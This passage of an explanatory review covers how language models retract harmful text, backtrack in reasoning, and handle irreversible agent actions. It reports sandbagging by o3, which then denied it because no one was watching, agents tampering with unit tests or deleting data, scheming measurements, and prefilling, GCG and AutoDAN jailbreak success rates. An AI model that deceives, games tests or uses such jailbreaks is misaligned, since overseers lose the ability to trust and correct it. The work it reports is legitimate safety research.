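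The resets delayed the first visible word by about a second on the safety tests and lowered the rate of useful output by about 12%. An operator can reduce this slowdown by subtracting a constant from the reset token's score before the program picks the next token, which shifts the criterion for resetting. A small subtraction removed most of the delay at a similar level of safety, but the largest one doubled the share of unsafe answers.

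The team also tried several *jailbreaks*, attempts to get around a model's safety training. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer, such as "Sure, I'm happy to help with that", and the model continues from there. This succeeded 85.0% of the time against the ordinary Llama and 2.6% against the resetting version. The success rate of GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply, fell from 62.5% to 16.5%. A version of GCG designed to suppress the reset token as well succeeded 21.0% of the time. AutoDAN, which automatically rewrites handmade jailbreaks, still succeeded 37.0% of the time against the resetting version of Llama and 60.0% against that of Gemma.

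These results are good for a method that included no training against attacks, but they are from 2024 and cover only small models. The attackers also could not block the reset token directly, whereas anyone running a downloaded copy of the model could.

### Removing only the bad part

A full restart suits a request that the model should have refused, because nothing in the draft is worth keeping. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that has written pages of accurate code and then adds one offensive comment. A restart makes no sense in that case, because it would throw away the code just to remove the comment.

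BSAFE lets the model return to any point in its answer. The model writes a marker that begins a correction, repeats the offending passage exactly, writes a second marker and then gives a replacement. The markers can indicate the kind of violation, so an operator can adjust the corrections for each kind separately. A medical researcher, for example, could turn off corrections that remove medical information.

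Sel and several of the same colleagues simplified the command a year later in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026). In their method, RLBF, the model writes one marker for the type of violation and another for the number of tokens to remove, then continues with the answer. The removed words disappear only from the text delivered to the user and stay in the model's own context, as in the reset method.

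Suppose a model has written 200 words of sound advice about leadership and then adds "A good leader is a man". Counting each word and each marker as one token, the three methods would correct it like this:

| Method | What the model writes next | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | a reset marker, the 200 words again, "A good leader is a person" | 207 |
| BSAFE | a marker for sexism, "a man", a replacement marker, "a person" | 6 |
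| RLBF | a marker for the type of violation, a marker for "remove two tokens", "a person" | 4 |

The difference between BSAFE and RLBF grows with the length of the violation, because BSAFE has to repeat the harmful passage. In tests, RLBF used about 73 fewer tokens per correction, which the team estimates saves 2.5 to 3.5 seconds on typical servers.

Editing saves work in harmless writing too. Diab also trained one model to edit a draft in place and another of the same size to write out the whole revised text. The editing model needed a third as many steps and scored higher on one standard editing test. But the rewriting model was better at leaving correct text alone.

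A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, wrote 128,000 questions and answers for BSAFE's training data. The answers start normally, turn harmful partway through and then correct the harmful part. Sel and colleagues tested the trained model on 100 prefilled answers that began helpfully and then became toxic. Ordinary Gemma 2 9B continued the harmful text in 52% of cases, compared with 45% for a version trained with a reset method and 9% for BSAFE.

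That comparison favours BSAFE in two ways. The reset version followed another group's recipe instead of using Zhang and colleagues' token, and the test answers had the same structure as BSAFE's training examples. The result shows that training on violations in the middle of an answer helps a model deal with them, but it doesn't separate the benefit of that training from the benefit of deleting only part of the text.

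### A hidden cost in the training examples

BSAFE appeared to leave the model's other abilities intact. On school maths, Gemma 2 9B scored 66.4% before the training and 66.6% after. However, the training data included practice problems from both maths collections used for testing, so those scores could have stayed level even if the model had become worse at other tasks.

The 2026 team compared a model trained on BSAFE's kind of data with an ordinary one on requests from real conversations, using Gemini 2.0 as the judge. The ordinary model won 71.8% of the comparisons and the BSAFE model 28.2%. The team blames the artificial training examples, which tended to be generic and of low quality. The text after each correction also came from a different model, so it could differ from what the model being trained would naturally write.

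Their new recipe, BSAFE+, reverses the order of work:

1. The model that will receive the training answers a real request well.
2. Another prompt produces a harmful passage that fits the topic, and a program inserts it at a random point in the answer.
3. Training teaches the model to remove the passage and carry on with its own original text.

Because the harmful passage is inserted, the program has the exact number of tokens to delete and the text that should come next. A model trained this way won 49.4% of comparisons with the ordinary one, so the loss had almost disappeared.

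### Rewarding a good retraction

BSAFE+ teaches a model to remove violations that someone else inserted. RLBF adds reinforcement learning on violations the model produces itself. During training, the model answers requests freely while a second model, the critic, looks for harmful passages. The reward depends on both what the model wrote and how it handled any harmful passages.

| What happened | Reward |
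|---|---|
| No violation and no retraction | +1.0 |
| Violation, then a successful correction | +1.0 |
| Violation, then a correction that is unsafe, incoherent or useless | −0.2 |
| Retraction of harmless text | −0.5 |
| Violation left in place | −1.0 |

These values imply a criterion. Suppose p is the chance that the latest passage is harmful, every correction succeeds, and nothing else in the answer matters. Retracting a harmful passage raises the reward from −1 to +1, a gain of 2. Retracting a harmless one lowers it from +1 to −0.5, a loss of 1.5. The model should therefore retract when

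$$2p > 1.5\,(1-p), \qquad \text{or } p > \tfrac{3}{7} \approx 43\%$$

A developer who considered a missed violation ten times as bad as a needless retraction would want the model to retract when the probability of a violation exceeds about 9%, and could train it to do so by changing the rewards.

The table below gives the share of attacks that succeeded across five models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families. In the first test, an attacker inserted harmful text partway through the answer. In the second, users simply made harmful requests.

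| Method | Inserted harmful text | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 68–81% | 24–28% |
| Reinforcement learning without retraction | 61–72% | 22–25% |
| Circuit Breakers | 13–18% | 17–21% |
| BSAFE+ | 3–6% | 14–17% |
| RLBF | 3–7% | 1–2% |

Circuit Breakers, an earlier method, disrupts a model's hidden states when the model is about to produce something harmful. The model then writes incoherent text, so the method interrupts the harmful output without supplying an alternative.

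Reinforcement learning made a large difference on harmful requests, where any violation is the model's own, but it added nothing on inserted text for BSAFE+, which had already been trained on insertions. This is good evidence that a model learns to handle its own mistakes better by training on them than by training on artificial ones. Models trained with a weaker critic, which judged only 82% of a set of test answers correctly, still complied with just 2–4% of the harmful requests.

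Sel and colleagues suggest that RLBF also makes the model less inclined to write harmful text in the first place. But the rewards give the model little reason to avoid an initial violation, because a violation followed by a successful correction earns as much as a clean answer. In their ablation of one model, harmful requests succeeded 24% of the time before the training, 1% after it, and 18% when the team blocked the trained model's retraction commands. At most 6 of the 23 percentage points of improvement therefore came from better first drafts, unless the blocking itself disrupted the model.

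Blocking retraction only in the middle of the answer raised the rate to 7%. Much of the benefit evidently came from retractions elsewhere, presumably near the start, where a plain reset would have discarded little text.

Scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, which suggests that RLBF rarely disturbs ordinary answers. But few exam questions are borderline harmful, and the published results don't include how often the finished model retracts a harmless passage on a sensitive subject, such as a nurse's explanation of an overdose.

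A model can also learn to recover from bad text without deleting it, although deletion still matters for the reader of an answer. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, placed harmful reasoning by another model at the start of some training attempts and rewarded a safe final answer. Safety on jailbreak tests improved by an average of 21.0% over the same reinforcement learning without the planted reasoning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, start such attempts from the model's own unsafe reasoning, because a fixed set of examples covers only a small part of what can go wrong.

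### Returning to the last correct step

Harmful text is often easy to recognise once it is written, but a wrong step in a puzzle may look fine until much later. The model then has to work out how far back to go as well as when to stop. *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) introduces Pyligent, a training framework for this problem.

At each turn, the model can continue with another step, finish with an answer, or backtrack to an earlier step that it names. Training begins with correct solutions. The model then explores while a checking program labels its steps, and both its successes and its failures become new training examples. If a branch went wrong after step 2, the example shows the whole failed branch, then the command to return to step 2 and the reason for returning.

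Unlike the safety methods, Pyligent removes the failed steps from the model's context. Without a record of the mistake, the model could repeat it, so the program inserts a short note giving the reason for the failure and the first and last steps of the abandoned branch. On a mixed set of small Sudoku puzzles, models trained with these notes solved more than models trained without them.

Beresnev and colleagues grade each backtrack on how well it chose its target.

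| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | the target doesn't exist or is the current step | at step 2, "return to step 2" |
| Valid | the target is earlier, but returning there is not a confirmed correction | steps 1 and 2 are right, "return to step 1" |
| Correct | the model leaves a wrong step for a right one | steps 1 and 2 are right, step 3 is wrong, "return to step 1" |
| Perfect | the target is the last right step before the mistake | step 1 is right, steps 2 and 3 are wrong, "return to step 1" |

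The example of a valid backtrack is a false alarm, since nothing had gone wrong. The example of a correct backtrack discards a good step. Counting backtracks would give both the same weight as a perfect backtrack.

The first test was a maze of connected points in which the model saw only the exits from its current position. A very small model (0.6 billion parameters) solved 3.8% of the mazes after training on correct solutions alone and 76.5% after training with Pyligent. Nearly half of its backtracks (47.7%) were perfect. However, the model is shown when it has reached a dead end. As in the stop-signal task, the warning comes from outside the model, so the test measures recovery more than error detection.

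The gains were smaller elsewhere. On the mixed Sudoku set, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 82% of the puzzles, compared with 65% for the same model trained only on correct solutions. On the block-stacking task Blocksworld, the corresponding scores in the results table are 50.4% and 29.4%, a gain of 21 points, though the paper's abstract reports a gain of 13.

Better backtracking explains only part of that. On about a quarter of the Blocksworld problems, Pyligent succeeded and the comparison model failed, but backtracking contributed to only a little over 11% of those successes. The rest of the improvement probably came from the additional examples. The untrained model backtracked about 114 times per Blocksworld problem and solved none. In the Sudoku tests, more training on failed branches improved the backtracks but usually lowered the share of puzzles that Pyligent's models solved.

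### Correcting afterwards and holding back beforehand

RLBF has a feature of the brain's mechanism that most of the systems in earlier sections lack, because consequences teach it when to interrupt. Its training algorithm has the model answer the same request several times and compares each reward R with the average of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

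Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If six of eight attempts earn +1 and two earn −1, the mean is 0.5, so the successes are 0.5 above it and the failures 1.5 below. The numerator of A, which is an attempt's reward minus the group's mean, is close to a reward prediction error, with the mean as the expected reward. Both signals make the learner less likely to repeat whatever turned out worse than usual.

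The NoGo pathway can keep a movement from starting, whereas a model that retracts has already written the words. The model has learned to respond to its own mistakes, but the ablation of RLBF suggests that it may be almost as likely to make them as before. Training that imitated the NoGo pathway more closely would reward the model more for an answer that needed no correction than for one it corrected.

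Sel and colleagues propose a small buffer between the model and the screen, which can hide retracted text from the user. At 50 tokens a second, holding back the latest 40 tokens adds 0.8 seconds of delay, and the user never sees any passage that the model retracts within those 40 tokens.

### What a model cannot take back

An email has no such buffer once the agent has sent it. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) distinguish an agent's context, which a program can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the world, which the program can only partly restore. They sort actions by what it takes to undo them.

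| Class | Example | How to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | reading a file | nothing to undo |
| Reversible | creating a file | delete it |
| Compensable | booking a ticket | cancel and pay the fee |
| Irreversible | deleting data that has no backup | impossible, or too costly |

These definitions imply that a more capable model still can't avoid the consequences of an action it has already taken. A model can retract an answer that no one has read because the answer is still only data that the program controls.

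Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable, since the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, are stricter and class any deliberate disclosure to outsiders as irreversible. The right answer depends on what the email says, because a second message can correct the time of a meeting but can't make the recipient forget a list of salaries.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for undoing an action exactly. The agent needs a full record of the earlier state, it must be able to restore that state without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. The last condition also limits how well a model can retract text. If a user reads a wrong dose and takes the medicine, deleting the sentence afterwards doesn't help.

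Even a change that looks reversible can be hard to undo without losing other work. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and a second writer then changed another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's mistake but also erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the test. Merging the changes kept that work, but when both had edited the same line, the program could only leave the file alone and defer the decision.

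*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that correcting the agent's context doesn't repair the world. Restoring the world can also make the context wrong, because the agent may still have a note that a file exists after the restoration has removed it. Few systems handle either problem. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer could undo effects outside the system.

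A model trained to retract could withdraw a command until the program carries it out. Retraction can therefore stop an agent's action only if the program waits before executing it, which makes retraction a way of holding the action back. The agents that cancelled a customer's flight too early would have had a chance to object in time if the program had waited.

Waiting before every command would be wasteful, since many do no lasting harm. Waghmare and Sufi's draft register of 536 tools rates 62% as having no effect on the world and 21% as irreversible. These ratings are uncertain, because a reviewer who co-wrote the paper agreed with only 75 of the 148 he rated, and he rated most of the others more cautiously. Zhai and colleagues recommend changing the tools themselves, so that more actions can be undone and irreversible steps come as late as possible. An email tool that held each message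 for a minute would give the agent time to take it back.

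## Does reinforcement learning on reasoning produce reconsidering by itself?

RLBF rewards a model for retracting harmful text, but a model may learn to reconsider its reasoning without a specific reward for doing so. After training that mainly rewarded right answers, many reasoning models write "wait" and try another approach. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such behaviours as arising "spontaneously". If ordinary training already teaches models to stop and reconsider, there is little reason to add modules or controllers for it.

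### How a reward for the answer could teach it

The usual example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025. According to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026), the model's training on maths, coding and logic gave one reward for a right final answer and another for using the required format. The training did not score the reasoning that led to the answer, yet the model learned to check its own work.

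As in RLBF, the training algorithm gives each attempt a value A, its reward relative to other attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and gets three right. Each right attempt has an A of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. Suppose also that the model changed course in three of the eight.

| | Attempts | Right | Average A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed course | 3 | 2 | +0.60 |
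| Carried straight on | 5 | 1 | −0.36 |

Training makes the successful attempts more likely, including any "wait" they contain, so the model will change course more often on similar problems.

This is an imprecise way to teach timing because every token in an attempt receives the same A, so no step gets direct credit for its own contribution, as *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) points out. If a successful attempt contains one "wait" that caught a mistake and five that interrupted correct steps, training reinforces all six. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, argue that this makes the model more likely to check its work after writing "wait", rather than more likely to write "wait" after an error. If no attempt changes course, training cannot reinforce doing so.

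### Where "wait" comes from

Kou and colleagues traced the word "wait" through the training histories of published models. In 18 cases, reinforcement learning started from a *base model* (one that has only learned to predict text) that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy on a set of maths problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the 18 cases the model still used "wait" less than once in 20,000 tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 models that learned by imitating written reasoning traces picked up the word.

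| Training stage | Maths accuracy, before and after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B: reinforcement learning | 10.8%, 91.4% | 0, under 0.01 |
| OLMo-3 7B: mid-training | 0.1%, 35.7% | 0.04, 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B: reinforcement learning from the base model | 52.3%, 84.9% | 5.07, 12.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, first taught to write "Wait": reinforcement learning | 41.0%, 77.6% | 7.52, 0 |

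The first base model scores so low partly because of the prompt format. OLMo-3's developers published versions from every stage of training, which lets us trace when the word appeared. It appeared in mid-training, a late stage of text prediction whose data included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning then more than doubled its frequency.

In the study in the last row, Kou and colleagues taught a small model to open sentences with "Wait" by training it on 512 traces. Reinforcement learning then removed the word, while accuracy nearly doubled. The word still almost disappeared when the team raised the length limit. This suggests that the cause was not just pressure towards shorter text, which could have arisen because many early responses hit the original limit and received no reward.

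Rewarding right answers therefore doesn't reliably teach a model to write "wait", and a model can improve enormously at maths without doing so. But how often a model writes "wait" is an imperfect measure of how often it reconsiders. Some DeepSeek-R1 models, for instance, recovered from most planted errors without openly correcting them.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for actual changes of strategy. They trained small models on maths, crossword clues and sliding-block puzzles, saved versions along the way and had GPT-4o mark the traces. Only about 6% contained a change of strategy, and the share did not grow with training. In the smallest model's maths traces, accuracy was 14% with a change and 33% without. Harder problems explain part of that gap, but even on the same problem a change went with accuracy 6 to 8 points lower.

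That doesn't prove that changing course does harm, since a model may change course because an attempt is already failing. The training was also weak, raising this model's maths score by only four points. Longer or more effective training might produce better-timed changes, although DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern: it was 20% accurate after a change and 54% accurate otherwise.

### A more sensitive alarm

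Kou and colleagues tested whether OLMo-3 produces "wait", "hmm", "actually" and similar words in the right places. They gave the model the opening steps of a solution in two versions, one correct and one with a planted arithmetic error, and recorded whether such a word appeared within the first two sentences of its continuation. Here, such a word counts as a stop, and the hit rates below are calculated from the published d' and criterion.

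| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 57% | 78% |
| False-alarm rate | 35% | 38% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 0.57 | 1.09 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.11 | −0.24 |
| Share of alarms with a real error behind them, if one step in ten is wrong | 15% | 19% |

This is the best evidence that no special mechanism is needed. The reward depended only on the answer, yet the model became better at telling errors from correct steps. Kou and colleagues had instead predicted that the words would become a habit with little connection to errors.

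The criterion also became more liberal, so the model flags errors more readily, whether or not there are any. This makes sense in maths, because a needless check uses a few tokens and a missed error loses the whole reward. With this criterion, most flags would still be false alarms if errors were rare, as the last row shows.

The improvement was less consistent when reinforcement learning came after other training on reasoning. In those models, d' rose from 0.82 to 1.02 at 7 billion parameters but fell from 0.97 to 0.86 at 32 billion. Each series comes from a single training run, and the test covers only planted arithmetic errors, which may be easier to notice than a flawed plan.

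### Does writing "wait" cause a correction?

Tsui found that "Wait" helps models correct planted mistakes, but tested it only on problems that contained one. Kou and colleagues tested the opposite case by inserting words after correct steps in OLMo-3's reasoning, at points where the model would otherwise have continued.

First, a program checked whether the model then changed a value it had just calculated. After reinforcement learning, "Wait" led to changed values 1.2 points less often than the neutral word "Next", a difference well within the margin of error. But when another language model reviewed 50 of the changes the program had flagged, it confirmed only five. Kou and colleagues therefore call this result uninformative, so it isn't evidence that "Wait" has no effect.

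They also had a language model judge whether each continuation revised the correct step.

| Inserted word | Revised by the base model | Revised after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 11.7% | 20.8% |
| Hold on | 13.3% | 21.3% |
| Next | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| None | 3.8% | 6.7% |

By this measure, "Wait" prompts revision, even of steps that don't need it, and "Hold on" works just as well. A second judge found a smaller gap between "Wait" and "Next" after training, about 6 points instead of 15. Neither figure is reliable, because the first judge missed almost three-quarters of the revisions that human experts saw in a sample.

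Such words probably lower the threshold for revising. If so, some of Tsui's improvement would come from a change in criterion, but his experiment and this one used different models, so their results can't be combined to calculate d'. According to the first judge, the needless revisions almost never turned a right value into a wrong one, so they did little harm.

A broader request to reconsider can do more harm. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had their models answer each maths problem again with an added sentence beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider". Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Their counts imply that about 23% of the wrong answers became right and about the same share of the right answers became wrong. The request helped because the models started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that was right 90% of the time would lose far more right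 answers than it gained. The benefit was larger when the model had been uncertain, so it is better to reconsider selectively.

### What the base model already has

If training on reasoning teaches a model to reconsider, it may do so by connecting parts the model already has. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, using the base model Llama 3.1 8B and a reasoning model made from it.

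1. The reasoning model wrote traces for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked.
2. The team ran the same traces through the base model and recorded its hidden states about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually near the start of the previous sentence.
3. They made a steering vector from the difference between these states and the average over the traces in general, and applied it to each model.

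The reasoning model then wrote "wait" and "hmm" much more often. A vector made from the reasoning model's own hidden states worked about as well and pointed in a similar direction. Neither vector made the base model backtrack.

The base model therefore seems to represent something that tends to come before backtracking, and later training connected that representation to backtracking itself. This connection was missing in the experiments where internal signs of error didn't affect what a model did. Ward and colleagues also ruled out the trivial explanation that the vector just raises the probability of the word "wait".

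The direction is only one part of the mechanism, since it is active throughout the traces and doesn't predict where the model backtracks. Random noise also made "wait" somewhat more common, though much less so than the vector did. The experiment measured success by counting words, so it doesn't show that the extra backtracks came after errors. The reasoning model had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces, a method called *distillation*, so its behavior can't show what reinforcement learning does.

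Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of training in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text. Wherever the base model and the reasoning model would choose different tokens, a classifier reads the reasoning model's hidden state and picks one of 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step. The hybrid then steers the base model toward that kind of step.

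For four models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models. On school maths, the largest base model rose from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the reasoning model's 97.2%. Choosing the kind of step at random cut the recovery to 20–28% in the two pairs tested. For distilled models, the recovery averaged 11%, and it was about zero for the pair Ward and colleagues had studied. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model *when* to use abilities it already has, while distillation also gives it new ones.

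A stop-and-reconsider mechanism needs good timing, so this result supports the view that ordinary training can supply it. But the hybrid times every kind of reasoning step, most of which have nothing to do with stopping. The four models also belong to the Open-Reasoner-Zero family, and the two that Kou and colleagues tested almost never write "wait", so what these models learned to time was rarely an announced change of course.

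### Changing an answer without words

Some models reason without writing out their steps. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that repeatedly passes its hidden state through the same layers before it answers. It can produce an answer after any number of passes, so researchers can read its current choice at each one.

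Cui and Ye tested Huginn on 260 multiple-choice questions. When asked how to classify starfish, Huginn first favoured "fish", then switched to the correct answer, "echinoderm". Cui and Ye counted a reversal when one answer led for at least three passes in a row, another later did the same, and the second became the final answer. Reversals occurred in 32% of cases, and Huginn's answers in those cases were 34% more accurate than in the rest. In 72% of reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question.

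The comparison is between different questions, so it doesn't show that reversing made the model more accurate. Suppose Huginn always starts with the option that sounds most like the question and moves to the right one only if it has learned the answer. Reversals and right answers would then occur together because both depend on what the model has learned, and making it reverse on other questions wouldn't help.

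Only 52% of the reversals ended on the right answer, which implies about 39% accuracy in cases without a reversal if the 34% is a relative difference. If it were in percentage points, those cases would score 18%, worse than guessing. A better comparison would count how many cases moved from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. Cui and Ye's breakdown of abandoned answers lists only wrong options, so it leaves out reversals that gave up a right answer. Blocking reversals in randomly chosen cases would test their effect directly.

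Cui and Ye varied the difficulty of the questions. Huginn's choice took 54% more passes to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were absurd. The model therefore adapts how long it deliberates without a controller, even though its training objective didn't call for this. That is evidence of useful flexibility, but taking longer to settle doesn't show that the model noticed a mistake.

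### When reconsidering stops helping

A model may learn to change course without learning when to settle on an answer. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) examined 6,000 traces that Qwen3-8B wrote on 60 competition maths problems. The same model, with its reasoning mode off, scored each line for how strongly it backtracked. They defined a *burst* as two or more such lines, each starting within 500 words of the one before. The results below are for the 2024 problems at a moderate score.

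| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 5,752 words | 14,898 words |
| Median position of the first backtrack | about 2,000 words | about 3,000 words |
| Average number of bursts | 1.8–1.9 | 4.7–4.8 |
| Chance that a line in the last twentieth of the trace backtracks | 4–5% | 21–25% |

More than nine in ten of the successful traces backtracked at least once, usually earlier than the failed traces did, so an early backtrack isn't a bad sign. The failed traces kept backtracking to the end.

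Length explains most of the difference in the number of bursts, since both groups had roughly one burst per 3,000 words. The last row is better evidence because it compares traces at the same relative position. Even so, a model that has found the answer may spend its last lines writing it up, which leaves little to reconsider. Wrong answers also come disproportionately from hard problems, so the bursts could be a sign that the model is stuck rather than the reason it fails. Eleven other combinations of model and test showed the same difference in bursts, though it was small on shorter science questions.

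Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi turned the pattern into a rule that abandons a trace when its backtracking so far suggests failure. After 2,000 words, the rule dropped 22% of the traces on the 2024 problems, and accuracy among the rest was 73.5%, compared with 73.2% for the full set. After 5,000 words, accuracy was 68.2%. The rule did much better than dropping every trace longer than those limits, but it was no use as an early warning, because a burst becomes informative only after the model has done most of its reasoning. By 12,000 words, accuracy under the rule reached 79.4%, slightly below the 80.6% from a plain limit of that length.

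### What a reward for answers leaves out

Ordinary training can produce some of the mechanism, but all the evidence comes from puzzles and questions where a mistake matters only if it affects the final answer. As in RLBF, recovering from a mistake earns as much reward as avoiding it, so the reward does little to encourage a model to stop *before* making one.

When a model takes actions, the same reward can train it not to reconsider. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at freeing disk space. In six it deletes the folder with the only copy of someone's photographs, and in two it stops to ask the owner, which leaves the disk full for now. If the grader checks only for free space, each deletion has an A of +0.58 and each question has an A of −1.73, so the agent learns not to ask. If the grader instead gives −1 for losing the photographs and 0 for asking, A becomes −0.58 for deleting and +1.73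 for asking.

This may partly explain why agents in DMAIC-Bench correctly reported a failed check and then carried on, although their developers' training rewards aren't public and the instructions clearly mattered too. The same algorithm can teach an agent to hold back if the grader detects the harm and the agent stops in at least one of the eight attempts. If it deletes the photographs in all eight, each attempt scores −1, every A is zero, and the agent learns nothing.

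## Would better stopping make AI systems safer?

An agent rewarded only for free disk space can learn not to ask before it deletes a folder. Herd hopes an agent could instead learn to pause when it is about to act against the rest of its training. His example is a coding agent whose program keeps failing its *unit tests*, small automatic checks of whether code works. The agent could edit the tests to make them pass. Herd suggests that with better metacognition, it might realize, before it declares "Let's hack!", that this goes against most of its training and instructions.

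His argument has three premises:

1. An agent's dispositions may be good on the whole, yet in some situations it acts against them.
2. If it reconsiders before acting, it will catch some of those cases.
3. An agent that keeps learning can also acquire new goals, and reconsidering will catch some of these before they take hold.

If all three are true, the agent's behaviour and goals should become more consistent. Herd compares this to how people often feel an urge to shout at or punch someone but usually stop themselves. He does not claim that the habit creates good values, and he leaves open how to measure an agent's overall dispositions.

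### When second thoughts help

Suppose an agent has a chance p of acting well in some situation, and that reconsidering means making the choice three times and going with the majority. If the three choices are independent, the chance of acting well becomes

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

Herd accepts the most obvious objection to his argument, which is that better metacognition would make a badly aligned system more consistently and more competently misaligned. An agent that acts well 80% of the time would improve to 90%, but one that acts well only 20% of the time would fall to 10%. He therefore wants better metacognition only as one part of a mix of safety methods.

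The formula also shows a weakness in the first premise, because what matters is how the agent tends to act in the situation at hand. An agent could behave well 99% of the time overall and still tamper with the tests four times out of five when nothing else will make the code pass. Thinking again in the same way would then make tampering more likely. A second look has to add something the first one lacked, such as a written rule or a judge that wasn't involved in the failed attempts to fix the bug.

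For the third premise, Herd imagines an agent that thinks "I just realized I should work hard on goal X" and saves this to memory as a high priority. Suppose one in 200 memory entries would shift the agent's goals. The chance of getting through 1,000 entries without such a shift is 0.7%. A review that catches 80% of the bad entries raises it to 37%, which is still not safe. A missed entry can also weaken later reviews if the agent judges new entries by its current goals, because those goals now include the changed one.

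### Reviewing actions, subgoals and memories

In *System 2 Alignment*, Herd had already proposed a review that could use a fixed standard, such as a written constitution. It would cover new subgoals and changes to memory as well as actions. Before any of these took effect, the reviewer would ask questions like these:

- Would this action spend the user's money in a way the user would dislike?
- Would this new belief change what the agent's goals mean in practice? An agent might decide, for example, that "person" includes every sentient being.
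- Does this subgoal conflict with a higher one? If the subgoal is to keep people from finding out about the plan, the decision should go to an outside reviewer.

The agent could review itself, but Herd expects that to work poorly. An agent asked "do you really want to do this?" would usually say yes, because that is why it was planning to do it.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, describes a worse failure in the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*. OpenAI's o3 detected a problem in its work but hid it when asked to review that work. Researchers showed o3 a record of its deliberately poor performance on a test and asked whether it had underperformed on purpose. Admitting it would count against the model. In its reasoning, o3 wrote that it obviously had and that nobody was monitoring the reasoning, then answered no.

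Herd therefore prefers a different model, or at least a fresh copy with less of the earlier text in its context. A fresh copy starts without the long reasoning that may have led the first copy to a bad goal. In Tsui's tests with planted errors, models corrected a mistake more often when it appeared in someone else's text, which gives some reason to expect a benefit. But a fresh copy has the same parameters as the original, so it can't be relied on to detect a fault that came from training.

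Herd also doubts that a rejection would always work. If a program inserts "no, do something else" into the agent's reasoning and lets it resume, the agent may return to the same plan. Withholding the command blocks an action more reliably, though the agent can still look for another way to do the same thing.

### Training models to reason about rules

The closest tested practice is *deliberative alignment*, the method OpenAI used for its o-series reasoning models. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the training in four stages:

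1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant safety rules in the model's instructions and have it answer requests, citing the rules in its reasoning. Another model that also has the rules scores the results, and the developers keep the good ones.
3. Remove the rules from the instructions and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules and reason about them.
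4. Use reinforcement learning, with rewards from the scoring model.

In one example, a user who runs a pornographic website asks for an untraceable payment method so the police can't find him. He disguises the request with a simple cipher and tells the model not to print the decoded message. OpenAI's o1 decodes the request in its reasoning, compares it with the policy, detects the trick and refuses.

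OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and was also less likely to refuse harmless requests. Simply refusing more often would have improved the first result but worsened the second, so this looks like a gain in sensitivity. But o1 was also a stronger reasoner than GPT-4o, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the safety training.

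### Training against deception

OpenAI and Apollo later applied the method to *scheming*, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. Since models at the time rarely made such long-term plans, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) measures *covert actions*, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. Under the new rules, the model was not to take covert actions, and if it couldn't comply, it was to refuse and alert someone. If it was unsure whether something broke the main rules, it was to assume that it did. This last instruction sets a criterion by telling the model to stop readily.

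Hobbhahn explains how the team guarded against training the model to stop too readily. In some tasks, the model could succeed only by secretly breaking a rule, so the right response was to refuse. Because a model could earn full reward on these tasks by refusing everything, the team added nearly identical tasks that had an honest solution, and rewarded the model for finding it.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
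|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in realistic conversations | 31.4% | 14.2% |

The first two rows come from 26 evaluations, which different researchers built to be unlike the training tasks, so the models had learned more than a few specific refusals. Deception in realistic conversations fell by only about half. OpenAI says the two kinds of measurement aren't directly comparable and that it doesn't fully understand the difference.

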